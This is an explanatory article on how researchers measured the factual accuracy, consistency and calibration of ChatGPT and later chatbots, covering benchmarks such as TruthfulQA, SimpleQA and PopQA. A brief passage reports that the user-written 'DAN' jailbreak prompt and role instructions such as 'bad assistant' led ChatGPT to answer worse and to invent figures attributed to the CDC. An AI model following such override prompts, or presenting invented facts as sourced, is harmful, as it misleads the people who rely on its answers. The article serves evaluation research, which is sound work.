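# How the factual accuracy and consistency of ChatGPT-style chatbots were tested in 2023

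## What ChatGPT was in early 2023 and what outsiders could observe

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in written prose. The American company OpenAI released it on the web on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had more than 100 million users, who asked it for essays, translations, computer code and plain facts. Some of its factual answers were wrong but read as smoothly as the correct ones. Researchers outside OpenAI therefore began to measure the chatbot's reliability, meaning the degree to which its answers are true, agree with one another and express warranted confidence. They had to rely mostly on the answers themselves, because OpenAI did not disclose the program's training data or inner workings.

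On 1 March 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, testified that he "just never thought it could be made up", according to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). The court imposed a $5,000 penalty in June, the ABA Journal reported in *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

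### Releases and early testing

OpenAI changed the chatbot often in its first months. Two dates matter most for interpreting that year's tests. On 1 March 2023, the company opened an API (application programming interface), a paid service that lets other programs send text to the model and receive its replies. On 14 March, it released GPT-4, a stronger model. The other dates come from OpenAI's release notes.

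| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, free, on a web page |
| 15 December 2022 | Update; fewer refusals to answer |
| 9 January 2023 | Update to the model, with "improved factuality" |
| 30 January 2023 | Update to the model, for factuality and mathematics |
| 9 February 2023 | Choice of a faster version for subscribers to the paid plan, ChatGPT Plus |
| 13 February 2023 | Faster version becomes the subscribers' default; changes to the free version to serve more users |
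| 1 March 2023 | API access to the model gpt-3.5-turbo |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4, for subscribers |

Before March 2023, even subscribers paying $20 a month could use ChatGPT only through its web page (The Decoder, *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API*, 2023). In *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023) tested whether the chatbot could tell if a tweet favoured or opposed a politician or a cause. They entered 860 tweets by hand, which took more than twenty hours because the page accepted about 40 queries an hour. By the time they turned to a second set of 2,157 tweets, OpenAI had withdrawn the version they started with, so they finished on a later one, using an unofficial tool that sent the questions automatically.

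Testing by hand also affected the data. Aiyappa and colleagues put many tweets into a single conversation, where earlier tweets could influence later answers, and they noticed that replies shrank to single words as the hourly limit approached. Questions typed into the web page could also be used in later training. *ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages* (2023) avoided part of this by opening a new chat for every block of 15 items, with twenty blocks per task and language, and copied each list of answers into a text file. It used the web page even after the API was available, on the reasonable ground that most people did the same.

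The API made testing cheap. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists a price of $0.002 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so ten thousand exchanges of a hundred tokens each would have cost two dollars. Testers could now also request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, that OpenAI promised not to alter. GPT-4 remained harder to test at scale. For *In ChatGPT We Trust?*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) were limited by a monthly spending cap of $120, enough for about 1,000 questions asked five times each.

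### How OpenAI trained the model

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI trained the model on a very large body of text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. This first stage of training, called pretraining, produced the model behind ChatGPT, one of the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022.

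A good predictor of web text is not yet a good assistant. Given a question, it may carry on with five more questions, because web pages contain lists of questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described OpenAI's remedy, which they had applied to a model called InstructGPT. It has three steps:

1. Contractors (OpenAI hired 40) write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on these demonstrations. The set held about 13,000 requests.
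2. The model produces several answers to each of some 33,000 requests, and contractors rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict which answer people will prefer.
3. The first model answers about 31,000 further requests. The reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the first model towards higher scores.

OpenAI (2022) used the same method for ChatGPT, with some changes in the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could draw on suggestions from a model.

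### Why such a model writes fluent falsehoods

A model trained to predict the next word learns to produce likely text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so the model can learn them almost perfectly, but birthdays are arbitrary. After seeing thousands of sentences about birthdays, it has learned that a date belongs after "was born on", but nothing about which date is correct for an obscure person.

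Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this intuition into a lower bound on errors. Take a collection of plausible statements, some valid (the set V) and the rest errors (the set E), and suppose generously that the training text contains only valid ones. Now consider a task that looks easier than writing. Half the time someone draws a statement from the training distribution, half the time at random from the errors, and the model has to sort it as valid or not. Any language model can do this: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that sorts badly must then also write badly:

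error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two arises because an error that the model wrongly accepts counts for 1/(2|E|) in the sorting task, yet the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Wrongly rejecting valid statements also leads to errors in what the model writes. If the model is well calibrated, it gives the rejected statements as a group about as much probability as they have in the training text. Each valid statement among them can have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so most of the remaining probability falls on errors. The term δ measures how far the model departs from calibration in this sense, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small.

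Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny and the bound is strong. It matches an earlier result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur exactly once, we should expect false answers on at least a fifth of them.

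None of this makes falsehoods inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the human-feedback stage could in principle teach a model to say so at the right moments. OpenAI gave three reasons why this was difficult in its launch post for ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning, the third step above, had "no source of truth". Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The demonstrations also misled the model, because the best answer depends on what the model knows, while the people writing the demonstrations relied on what they knew themselves. If a trainer's answer includes a date the model doesn't know, for example, the model learns to give some date rather than say it doesn't know.

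Kalai and colleagues add a fourth reason, which is how testers score answers. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so tuning a model to do well on them rewards guessing.

The result is commonly called hallucination, which means content that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported, or that contradicts the text the model was given. The two kinds are usually called intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the given text, as when a summary reports a profit but the article reported a loss. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that no source supports, such as the Avianca cases.

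Whether a statement counts as a hallucination can depend on the task. Ouyang and colleagues looked at tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. They found made-up information in 41% of the outputs of GPT-3, the older model they started from, and in 21% of InstructGPT's. An added detail counted against the model even if it was true. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) proposes that a model can make mistakes even when the prompt contains the right evidence, because a pairing that was frequent in the training text can outweigh what the prompt says.

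### Temperature, and why the same question gets different answers

The model gives each candidate word a probability, and a separate rule uses those probabilities to pick one. ChatGPT's rule was partly random, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls the amount of randomness. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three candidate words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the probabilities stay the same at temperature 1. They become about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely word approaches 100%.

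At temperature 1, the model in this example therefore picks a word other than the most likely one four times in ten. The effect builds up because the model predicts each word from the text so far, including the words it has already picked, so an answer that happens to open with "Yes" will go on to justify a yes.

Shen and colleagues kept the API's default temperature of 1, asked every question five times and reported averages. People who used the web page could not see or change the temperature. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023), which reports tests done on that page in February and March, lists this as a limitation "making the results difficult to reproduce". OpenAI also warned in its launch post that ChatGPT might claim not to know the answer to a question phrased one way, but answer correctly when it was phrased another way.

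### Four things a tester can measure

Accuracy is the share of answers or claims that are correct according to a stated source. If a chatbot names the capitals of 50 countries and 45 of its answers match an atlas, its accuracy is 90%.

Consistency means giving compatible answers to inputs that logically require them. A chatbot that names Canberra as the capital of Australia and a minute later names Sydney is inconsistent. Consistency checks are attractive because a tester can spot this contradiction without a reference answer. Without one, however, the tester would miss the error if the chatbot answered "Sydney" twenty times out of twenty.

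Calibration is how closely a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it says "I am 90% sure" with each of a hundred answers and about ninety are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only sixty are right, it is overconfident.

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the answer is unknown. Asked what a stranger had for breakfast, a chatbot should abstain.

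In a small trial in May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (reading the dates day first, as the prompt required). All three answers were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn, and no two agreed. Declining to answer would have been correct each time.

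### What outsiders could see

How much a tester can find out about a model depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, the tester can only send text and read the text that comes back. With white-box access, the tester can inspect the whole model, including its internal numbers, and train it further. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between.

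In work on factual errors, grey-box access usually means that the tester also sees the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced. These are useful because a low probability on a name or date may indicate a guess. But in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the term means that investigators of AI accidents have logs and instructions from the company that runs the system.

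In early 2023, outsiders had only black-box access to ChatGPT. The API allowed faster querying and control over temperature, but it did not provide word probabilities. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) cited this limitation as a reason for its proposed method, which detects invented facts from text alone. OpenAI had access to the probabilities, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration using those the model gave to options A to D in multiple-choice questions. Anyone who saw only text could not make that measurement. The report also does not disclose GPT-4's size, data or training method.

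Casper and colleagues point to several weaknesses of black-box testing. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so the results depend on which questions the tester chooses. The tester also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, and a refusal might come from either. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for a further kind of access, to documents and training data. Without it, nobody can check directly whether the test was in a model's training data.

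Outsiders could not be sure that the model they tested through the API was the same as the one on the ChatGPT web page. OpenAI stated that gpt-3.5-turbo was "the same model used in the ChatGPT product", but *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023) noted that no official document linked the versions on the web page to the models and settings in the API. Later models raise the same doubt. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared API and chatbot results for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine test sets. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and agreement between repeated runs was 2.1 points higher. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between two successive models, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Changing the API's instructions, sampling settings and reasoning settings to imitate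 the web page did not reliably remove the difference.

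## Question sets with known answers

The most direct way to measure factual accuracy is to ask a chatbot questions whose answers the tester knows and count how many it gets right. Researchers call such a set a benchmark. Most of the benchmarks they tried on ChatGPT in early 2023 were older than the chatbot and suited programs that reply with a letter or a short phrase. ChatGPT tended to reply in full sentences, so testers had to decide which part of a reply was the answer and how closely it had to match the correct one.

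### From a question to a score

Some benchmarks supply a passage that contains the answer, so a high score mainly shows reading comprehension. Others supply no passage, so the model has to rely on what it retained from training. In a large test of ChatGPT in spring 2023, Shen and colleagues also sorted questions by the form of the answer: yes/no, multiple-choice, extractive (a phrase from the passage), and abstractive (the model's own words).

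Testers then write a prompt that combines the question with any passage or options and an instruction about the format of the answer. Adding worked examples to the prompt can often raise scores, but Shen and colleagues left them out because average users might not know the technique.

The tester then has to find the answer in the reply. For a multiple-choice question, a program can search for "(A)" or "(B)". When a ChatGPT reply didn't follow the requested format, two annotators read it independently and then agreed on which answer it gave.

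Scoring is easy when the answer is a letter: the tester simply reports the accuracy. Free text is harder, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are both right. A common solution is to count the words that the model's answer shares with the reference answer, meaning the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. Word-overlap F1 combines two fractions:

precision = shared words / words in the model's answer

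recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-L also accounts for word order. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The length of that sequence can then replace the number of shared words in the same formulas.

Neither score measures whether an answer is true. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra is the capital of Australia". If we count every word, three possible answers score as follows:

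| Model's answer | F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Australia is the capital of Canberra | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Canberra | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The first answer shares five of its six words with the reference, so its precision and recall are both 5/6. The only correct answer of the three gets by far the lowest score because it is short.

The problem is smaller if the reference answer is a single name. The answer "Sydney" scores zero against the reference "Canberra". But a wordy answer then loses points even when it is right. "The capital is Canberra" scores only 0.4, because three of its four words aren't in the reference. An F1 of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the answers were wrong.

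### TruthfulQA

A benchmark can also target one cause of error. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They were concerned with what they called imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model makes because they are likely in its training text. GPT-3 gets a multiplication wrong because it has failed to learn the pattern, but it may answer that cracking your knuckles could give you arthritis because it has learned that people often write this.

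Lin and colleagues first wrote questions for the benchmark, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 without trying them on the model. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracy theories, and half are no longer than nine words. Each comes with true and false reference answers and a source.

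TruthfulQA counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even though it is correct within astrology. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100%, so Lin and colleagues also recorded whether each answer was informative. They graded the answers themselves and trained a second model to imitate their grading.

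The best model tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A human participant answered a random sample of 250 questions, with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question. Of those answers, 94% were true and 87% were both true and informative.

Larger models generally did worse. Lin and colleagues asked four sizes of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of models similar to GPT-3, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. This could be because larger models imitate their training text better, or because the wording of the questions led them to make mistakes. To check, Lin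 and colleagues wrote control questions with the same syntax that did not involve misconceptions. Larger models did better on these, which supports the first explanation.

TruthfulQA scores have several limitations. More than half the questions are in the set because GPT-3 got them wrong, so 58% is not an estimate of how often GPT-3 told the truth in ordinary use. Newer models had an advantage because the questions weren't selected against them. The reference answers are also open to dispute. An outside reader shown 100 questions disagreed with 7% of the judgements, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the human participant's answers false. They suspected that both people had made some mistakes, but a difference between two models scoring above 90% could easily come from the reference answers. The questions have also been public since 2021, so later models may have seen them in training.

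The finding about size did not hold for chatbots. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Quantifying the Capabilities of LLMs across Scale and Precision*, tested two families of freely available chat models, Llama 2-Chat and Mistral, and in both the larger model was more truthful. However, they used only 66 of the questions. The largest Llama model answered 36 correctly (54.55%), but only 29 (43.94%) when its internal numbers were stored less precisely. The result is also compatible with the explanation given by Lin and colleagues, who had studied models trained mainly to imitate text and suggested that a different training objective would help more than size. Llama 2-Chat, like ChatGPT, had been trained on human feedback.

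By September 2025, TruthfulQA no longer distinguished well between the best models. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) listed it among the benchmarks that modern models had saturated, meaning they scored so high that they had little room to improve.

### The first broad tests of ChatGPT

Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues published the first version of *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* on 8 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. That version covered 21 datasets, and a revision covered 23. The datasets belonged to eight kinds of language task, such as summarization and translation, so factual accuracy was only part of what the researchers measured.

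ChatGPT averaged 64.33% accuracy across ten categories of reasoning (63.41% in the revision). It did better at deduction, where the conclusion follows from the given statements, than at induction, where the model has to generalize from examples. Bang and colleagues called it "an unreliable reasoner". They also found that it hallucinated, as other language models did, and that it produced more extrinsic hallucinations, which are claims from memory that no source supported. They attributed this to its lack of an external knowledge base.

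Bang and colleagues used only 30 to 200 examples per task, according to Shen and colleagues. If the true accuracy is 64%, a test with 30 questions can easily be off by 17 percentage points, and one with 200 questions by about 7. Averages over many tasks are more reliable, but differences between individual tasks are hard to trust with so few examples. Larger samples were laborious because ChatGPT's API did not yet exist when the first version of the paper appeared.

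Shen and colleagues could use the API for their test, published in April 2023. They began with about 10,400 questions from ten existing benchmarks, sampling from the larger ones. A program grouped the questions by topic, and the researchers discarded those that did not clearly fit any topic. This left 5,695 questions on 219 topics, which two of the researchers sorted into eight domains: history, law, medicine, science, social science, technology, recreation and a mixed category called general works. Because they discarded almost half the questions, the scores may differ from those on the full benchmarks.

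They sent every question five times to gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the dated snapshot from 1 March. The API let them add a separate instruction that assigned the model a role, but for the main test they left it empty. The average scores on seven of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Type of question | Questions | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Science, multiple choice | 414 | Accuracy | 91.6% |
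| BoolQ | Yes or no, from a passage | 487 | Accuracy | 84.9% |
| RACE | School reading exams, multiple choice | 984 | Accuracy | 84.6% |
| OpenbookQA | Science, multiple choice | 250 | Accuracy | 79.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, multiple choice | 600 | Accuracy | 76.6% |
| SQuAD1 | Phrase from a passage | 710 | F1 | 69.0% |
| SQuAD2 | As SQuAD1, with unanswerable questions added | 698 | F1 | 44.1% |

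On the other three, where ChatGPT answered in its own words, ROUGE-L scores ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5. One of these was TruthfulQA. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, and a popular myth may share most of its words with the correct answer, so the score can't replace the truthfulness ratings that Lin and colleagues made by reading the answers.

ChatGPT did worse on law than on most other subjects. Shen and colleagues compared each domain with the overall average for the same form of question:

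| Form of question | Law | Recreation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −3.18 | +3.21 |
| Multiple choice | −1.62 | +0.15 |
| Extractive | −11.97 | +18.31 |
| Abstractive | −4.29 | +4.09 |

The gap was by far the largest on extractive questions, which give the model a passage and ask it to pick out a phrase. A poor score there is evidence that the model has trouble reading passages about law, but weak evidence that it doesn't know the law. On multiple-choice questions, the deficit was less than two percentage points. Shen and colleagues also warned that law, medicine and technology might be underrepresented in their set.

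Researchers read all five answers to each of 100 randomly chosen questions to identify errors. Invented facts were the most common failure, appearing in 6.8% of the answers, or about 34 of 500. For example, ChatGPT said that the victim in a US domestic violence case can drop the charges, but that decision belongs to the prosecutor. Other answers were careless (4.8%), mistook who or what the question referred to (3.8%) or showed a lack of knowledge (3.4%).

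GPT-4 did only slightly better overall. It scored 79.03% on CommonsenseQA, a gain of 2.43 points. But the spending limit restricted Shen and colleagues to testing GPT-4 on a random sample of 1,000 questions, and only about 105 of those would have come from CommonsenseQA. The gain amounts to two or three questions, which could be chance. The test gives little support for a large improvement on these benchmarks and was too small to measure a modest one.

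Assigning ChatGPT a role had mixed effects. Telling it to act as an assistant or an expert raised its OpenbookQA score by 1.5 to 3.9 points, but the score without a role varied by about two points between runs, so the smaller gains may be noise. ChatGPT did clearly better on SQuAD1, with an F1 of 75.1%, when told to act as an expert and reason step by step. Calling it "a bad assistant" didn't lower its scores on most benchmarks. When Shen and colleagues also told it to give convincing wrong answers, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 76.6% to 37.1%. The popular "DAN" ("do anything now") prompt, which users wrote to get around ChatGPT's restrictions, cut its accuracy on the RACE reading exams from 84.6% to 65.1%.

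Giving ChatGPT a role could also make its false answers more persuasive. When asked which states were more obese than West Virginia, ChatGPT in the roles of step-by-step expert and bad assistant made up precise figures and attributed them to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In a separate test, Shen and colleagues found that typing errors, visually similar characters and paraphrases could make ChatGPT change a correct answer to a wrong one.

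### Questions that have no answer

Most benchmarks contain only answerable questions, so they can't test whether a chatbot recognizes when it should decline to answer. Shen and colleagues included 410 unanswerable questions in their set. ChatGPT recognized 26.63% of them as unanswerable with GPT-3.5 and 14.29% with GPT-4. In one failure, it named Mozart as the composer of the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", although the composer is unknown.

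Unlike most of the other examples, that one mainly tested reading. Of the 410 questions, 356 came from SQuAD2, where a question counts as unanswerable if the supplied passage does not contain the answer. A model that answers such a question from its training data breaks the rules of the test, but its answer may be true. The other 54 questions, from TruthfulQA, came without a passage. The low rates therefore show that ChatGPT was bad at noticing when a text lacked an answer, which matters to someone asking about a contract, for example. They are much weaker evidence of how often it invents answers to questions that nobody can answer.

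The comparison between the two models is also rough, because a random sample of 1,000 questions would include only about 70 unanswerable ones, of which GPT-4 recognized around ten. GPT-4 wrongly treated 0.28% of the answerable questions as unanswerable, against 1.69% for GPT-3.5. Together, the two results suggest that GPT-4 was more inclined to answer, whether or not a question was answerable.

An instruction to refuse unanswerable questions raised GPT-3.5's recognition rate only slightly, to 29.36%, while the DAN prompt lowered it to 9.07%. When ChatGPT declined a question that had an answer, it most often said that the text did not mention the necessary information, and less often that it lacked knowledge. In one case, it was asked which brand to look for when buying tweed and rejected every option, even though Eddie Bauer was the only brand among them.

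### Facts that people rarely write about

Benchmarks tend to concentrate on famous people and places, which appear often in a model's training text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced *PopQA* to measure how accurately models answer questions about less famous subjects. It contains about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between two things. For example, a template turns the link between a film and its director into a question about who directed the film. The questions cover 16 such relationships, including occupation, author and country.

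For each question, the researchers looked up how many times a month people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. They used this to estimate how often the web discusses the subject, because companies often don't release their training text, and counting mentions in it would take a lot of resources even if they did. They marked an answer correct if any part of it exactly matched an accepted answer. This rule penalizes wordy answers less than F1 does, but it would also accept "Sydney, not Canberra" as the capital of Australia.

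The study came out in December 2022 and did not test ChatGPT. Its strongest model, a version of GPT-3 called davinci-003, answered 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, it scored 19%, while two much smaller models, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, scored 15% and 16%. Making models larger had mostly improved their memory for popular subjects, roughly as we would expect from the argument about birthdays in the previous section.

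Accuracy depended on the type of question as well as the subject's popularity. Models did fairly well on questions about a person's country, even for obscure people, presumably because a name often suggests the country. When asked about the colour of something, they often gave the most common answer, such as red. Some correct answers on PopQA are therefore guesses, and the models probably remembered even less than their scores suggest.

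*When Not to Trust Language Models* also tested whether adding a relevant Wikipedia paragraph to each question would improve accuracy. The added text raised davinci-003's accuracy by 7 percentage points. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters that was given a paragraph beat davinci-003 without one. For popular subjects, though, the paragraph sometimes caused large models to miss questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Adding paragraphs only for obscure subjects gave better results.

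### SimpleQA and its successors

By 2024, the best models scored too high on the older question sets for the results to be informative. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's replacement, SimpleQA. It has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The model has no passage to consult for the answer.

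SimpleQA's rules for writing questions dealt with many of the problems described above. Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time, so writers had to ask "which city" instead of "where". A second person then answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept it only if the two answers agreed. They also required that at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Because of this requirement, a SimpleQA score, like a TruthfulQA score, does not show how often a model gets everyday questions wrong.

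According to Wei and colleagues, who made SimpleQA, human trainers wrote its questions, and ChatGPT checked them for rule violations and tidied the grammar. *HalluLens* (2025), which proposes a similar benchmark called PreciseWikiQA, states instead that language models generated the questions.

SimpleQA uses a language model, rather than a count of shared words, to check each reply against the reference answer and grade it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades. They also had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated from the mismatches that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty, for instance because reputable sources gave different dates.

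The F-score used to summarize each model's grades does not measure word overlap. It is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions the model answered correctly and the percentage it got right among those it attempted. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest F-score in the first round, 44.8, with 42.7% of all questions correct. GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly but declined 35%, and its F-score of 35.0 was close to GPT-4o's 38.4.

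Haas and colleagues at Google found more faults in SimpleQA than its makers had found. It contained 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of all the answers were dates. Some reference answers were wrong, and the grading was too strict about numbers. When asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, one model answered 8,333 and was marked wrong because the reference answer was 8,282.

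SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned version of SimpleQA, has 1,000 questions. It includes at most one question per source page, removes near-duplicates, balances the topics and types of answer, and resolves conflicts between sources. It also allows a margin of error for about half of the numerical answers. For example, any number from 8,199 to 8,365 now counts as correct for a question about the UN Volunteers. It leaves out more than 800 questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content.

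Removing faulty questions makes a test easier, so Haas and colleagues compensated by favouring questions that leading models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had failed. This may partly explain why GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the new set, but it also came first on OpenAI's original.

These are some of the results from September 2025, for models without access to a search engine:

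| Model | Attempted | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of those attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 52.3 |
| o3 | 99.3% | 51.6% | 52.0% | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 34.4% | 35.5% | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 32.7% | 33.9% | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 28.3 |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were right equally often when they gave an answer, but Claude Opus 4 has about half the F-score because it declined almost two thirds of the questions, while GPT-5 answered nearly all of them. GPT-5 was wrong on about 44% of all the questions, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 4. Which is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and a different scoring rule could reverse their order.

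Models answered almost perfectly when Haas and colleagues let them use tools such as web search. The scores in the table therefore measure what models retained from training, and greatly understate how well a chatbot with a search engine can answer the same questions.

Most of SimpleQA's questions are on obscure subjects that few users would ask about. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (December 2025) tries to correct this with a set called FACTS Parametric, which starts from questions that reflect the interests of many users and keeps the ones that models still found difficult. Every answer has to appear in Wikipedia, which was very probably in a model's training data, so a wrong answer more likely means that the model failed to recall a fact than that it never had the chance to learn it.

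## Whether the chatbot knows when it does not know

A chatbot that gets 40% of its answers wrong can still be useful if people can tell which answers to check. Shen and colleagues' unanswerable questions tested only whether ChatGPT would decline to answer. Calibration tests give more detail because each answer comes with a confidence, a probability that it is right.

### Measuring calibration

The tester first puts answers with similar confidence into the same group and works out each group's accuracy. A calibration plot shows accuracy against confidence, and a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number by averaging the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

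ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers with 90% confidence and ten with 60%, and six are right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the 90% group and zero in the 60% group. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

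A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidences are useful. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that a program that answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE, though its confidence gives no hint of which answers are wrong. Many testers therefore also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The chatbot with the ECE of 0.15 has an AUROC of 0.5, because its answers were right just as often at 60% confidence as at 90%.

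### What OpenAI could measure and outsiders could not

The work of 2023 built on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues. Tian and colleagues cite it for the finding that large pretrained models produce well-calibrated probabilities after a simple rescaling. The paper also introduced a self-check in which the tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads off the probability the model assigns to the word "True". But Kadavath and colleagues looked only briefly at models trained on human feedback, as ChatGPT was.

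In March 2023, OpenAI published plots of GPT-4's calibration before and after the model's later training, which included human feedback. The questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. For each question, OpenAI recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D, grouped the options by probability and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. The pretrained model was "highly calibrated", meaning that its probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct, but the later training made its calibration significantly worse. The two versions scored equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the later training hadn't made the model less knowledgeable.

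Tian and colleagues suggest why training on human feedback might worsen calibration. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs, so if B is right in 70% of similar cases, the best probability for B is 70%. Human feedback rewards the answer that people prefer, so the model does better by putting nearly all its probability on B. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation with tests of three versions of Mistral-7B, a freely available model. The pretrained version and the version trained on demonstrations were better calibrated than the version also trained on people's preferences between answers, which was significantly miscalibrated.

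Outsiders couldn't repeat this test on ChatGPT because they saw only its text and had no pretrained version to compare it with. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), a rare study with access to probabilities, used practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. Tian and colleagues instead compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2, whose internals are public, and found that human feedback generally worsened calibration there too.

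### Asking the chatbot how sure it is

Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and the chat version of Llama 2 to state their confidence in their answers. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA. The simplest prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Other prompts asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, or for a phrase such as "almost certain" instead of a number. The researchers converted these phrases to probabilities using a survey of 123 people.

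For comparison, they also estimated the model's actual probabilities by asking each question ten times and counting how many replies gave the most common answer. These were the calibration errors, where lower is better:

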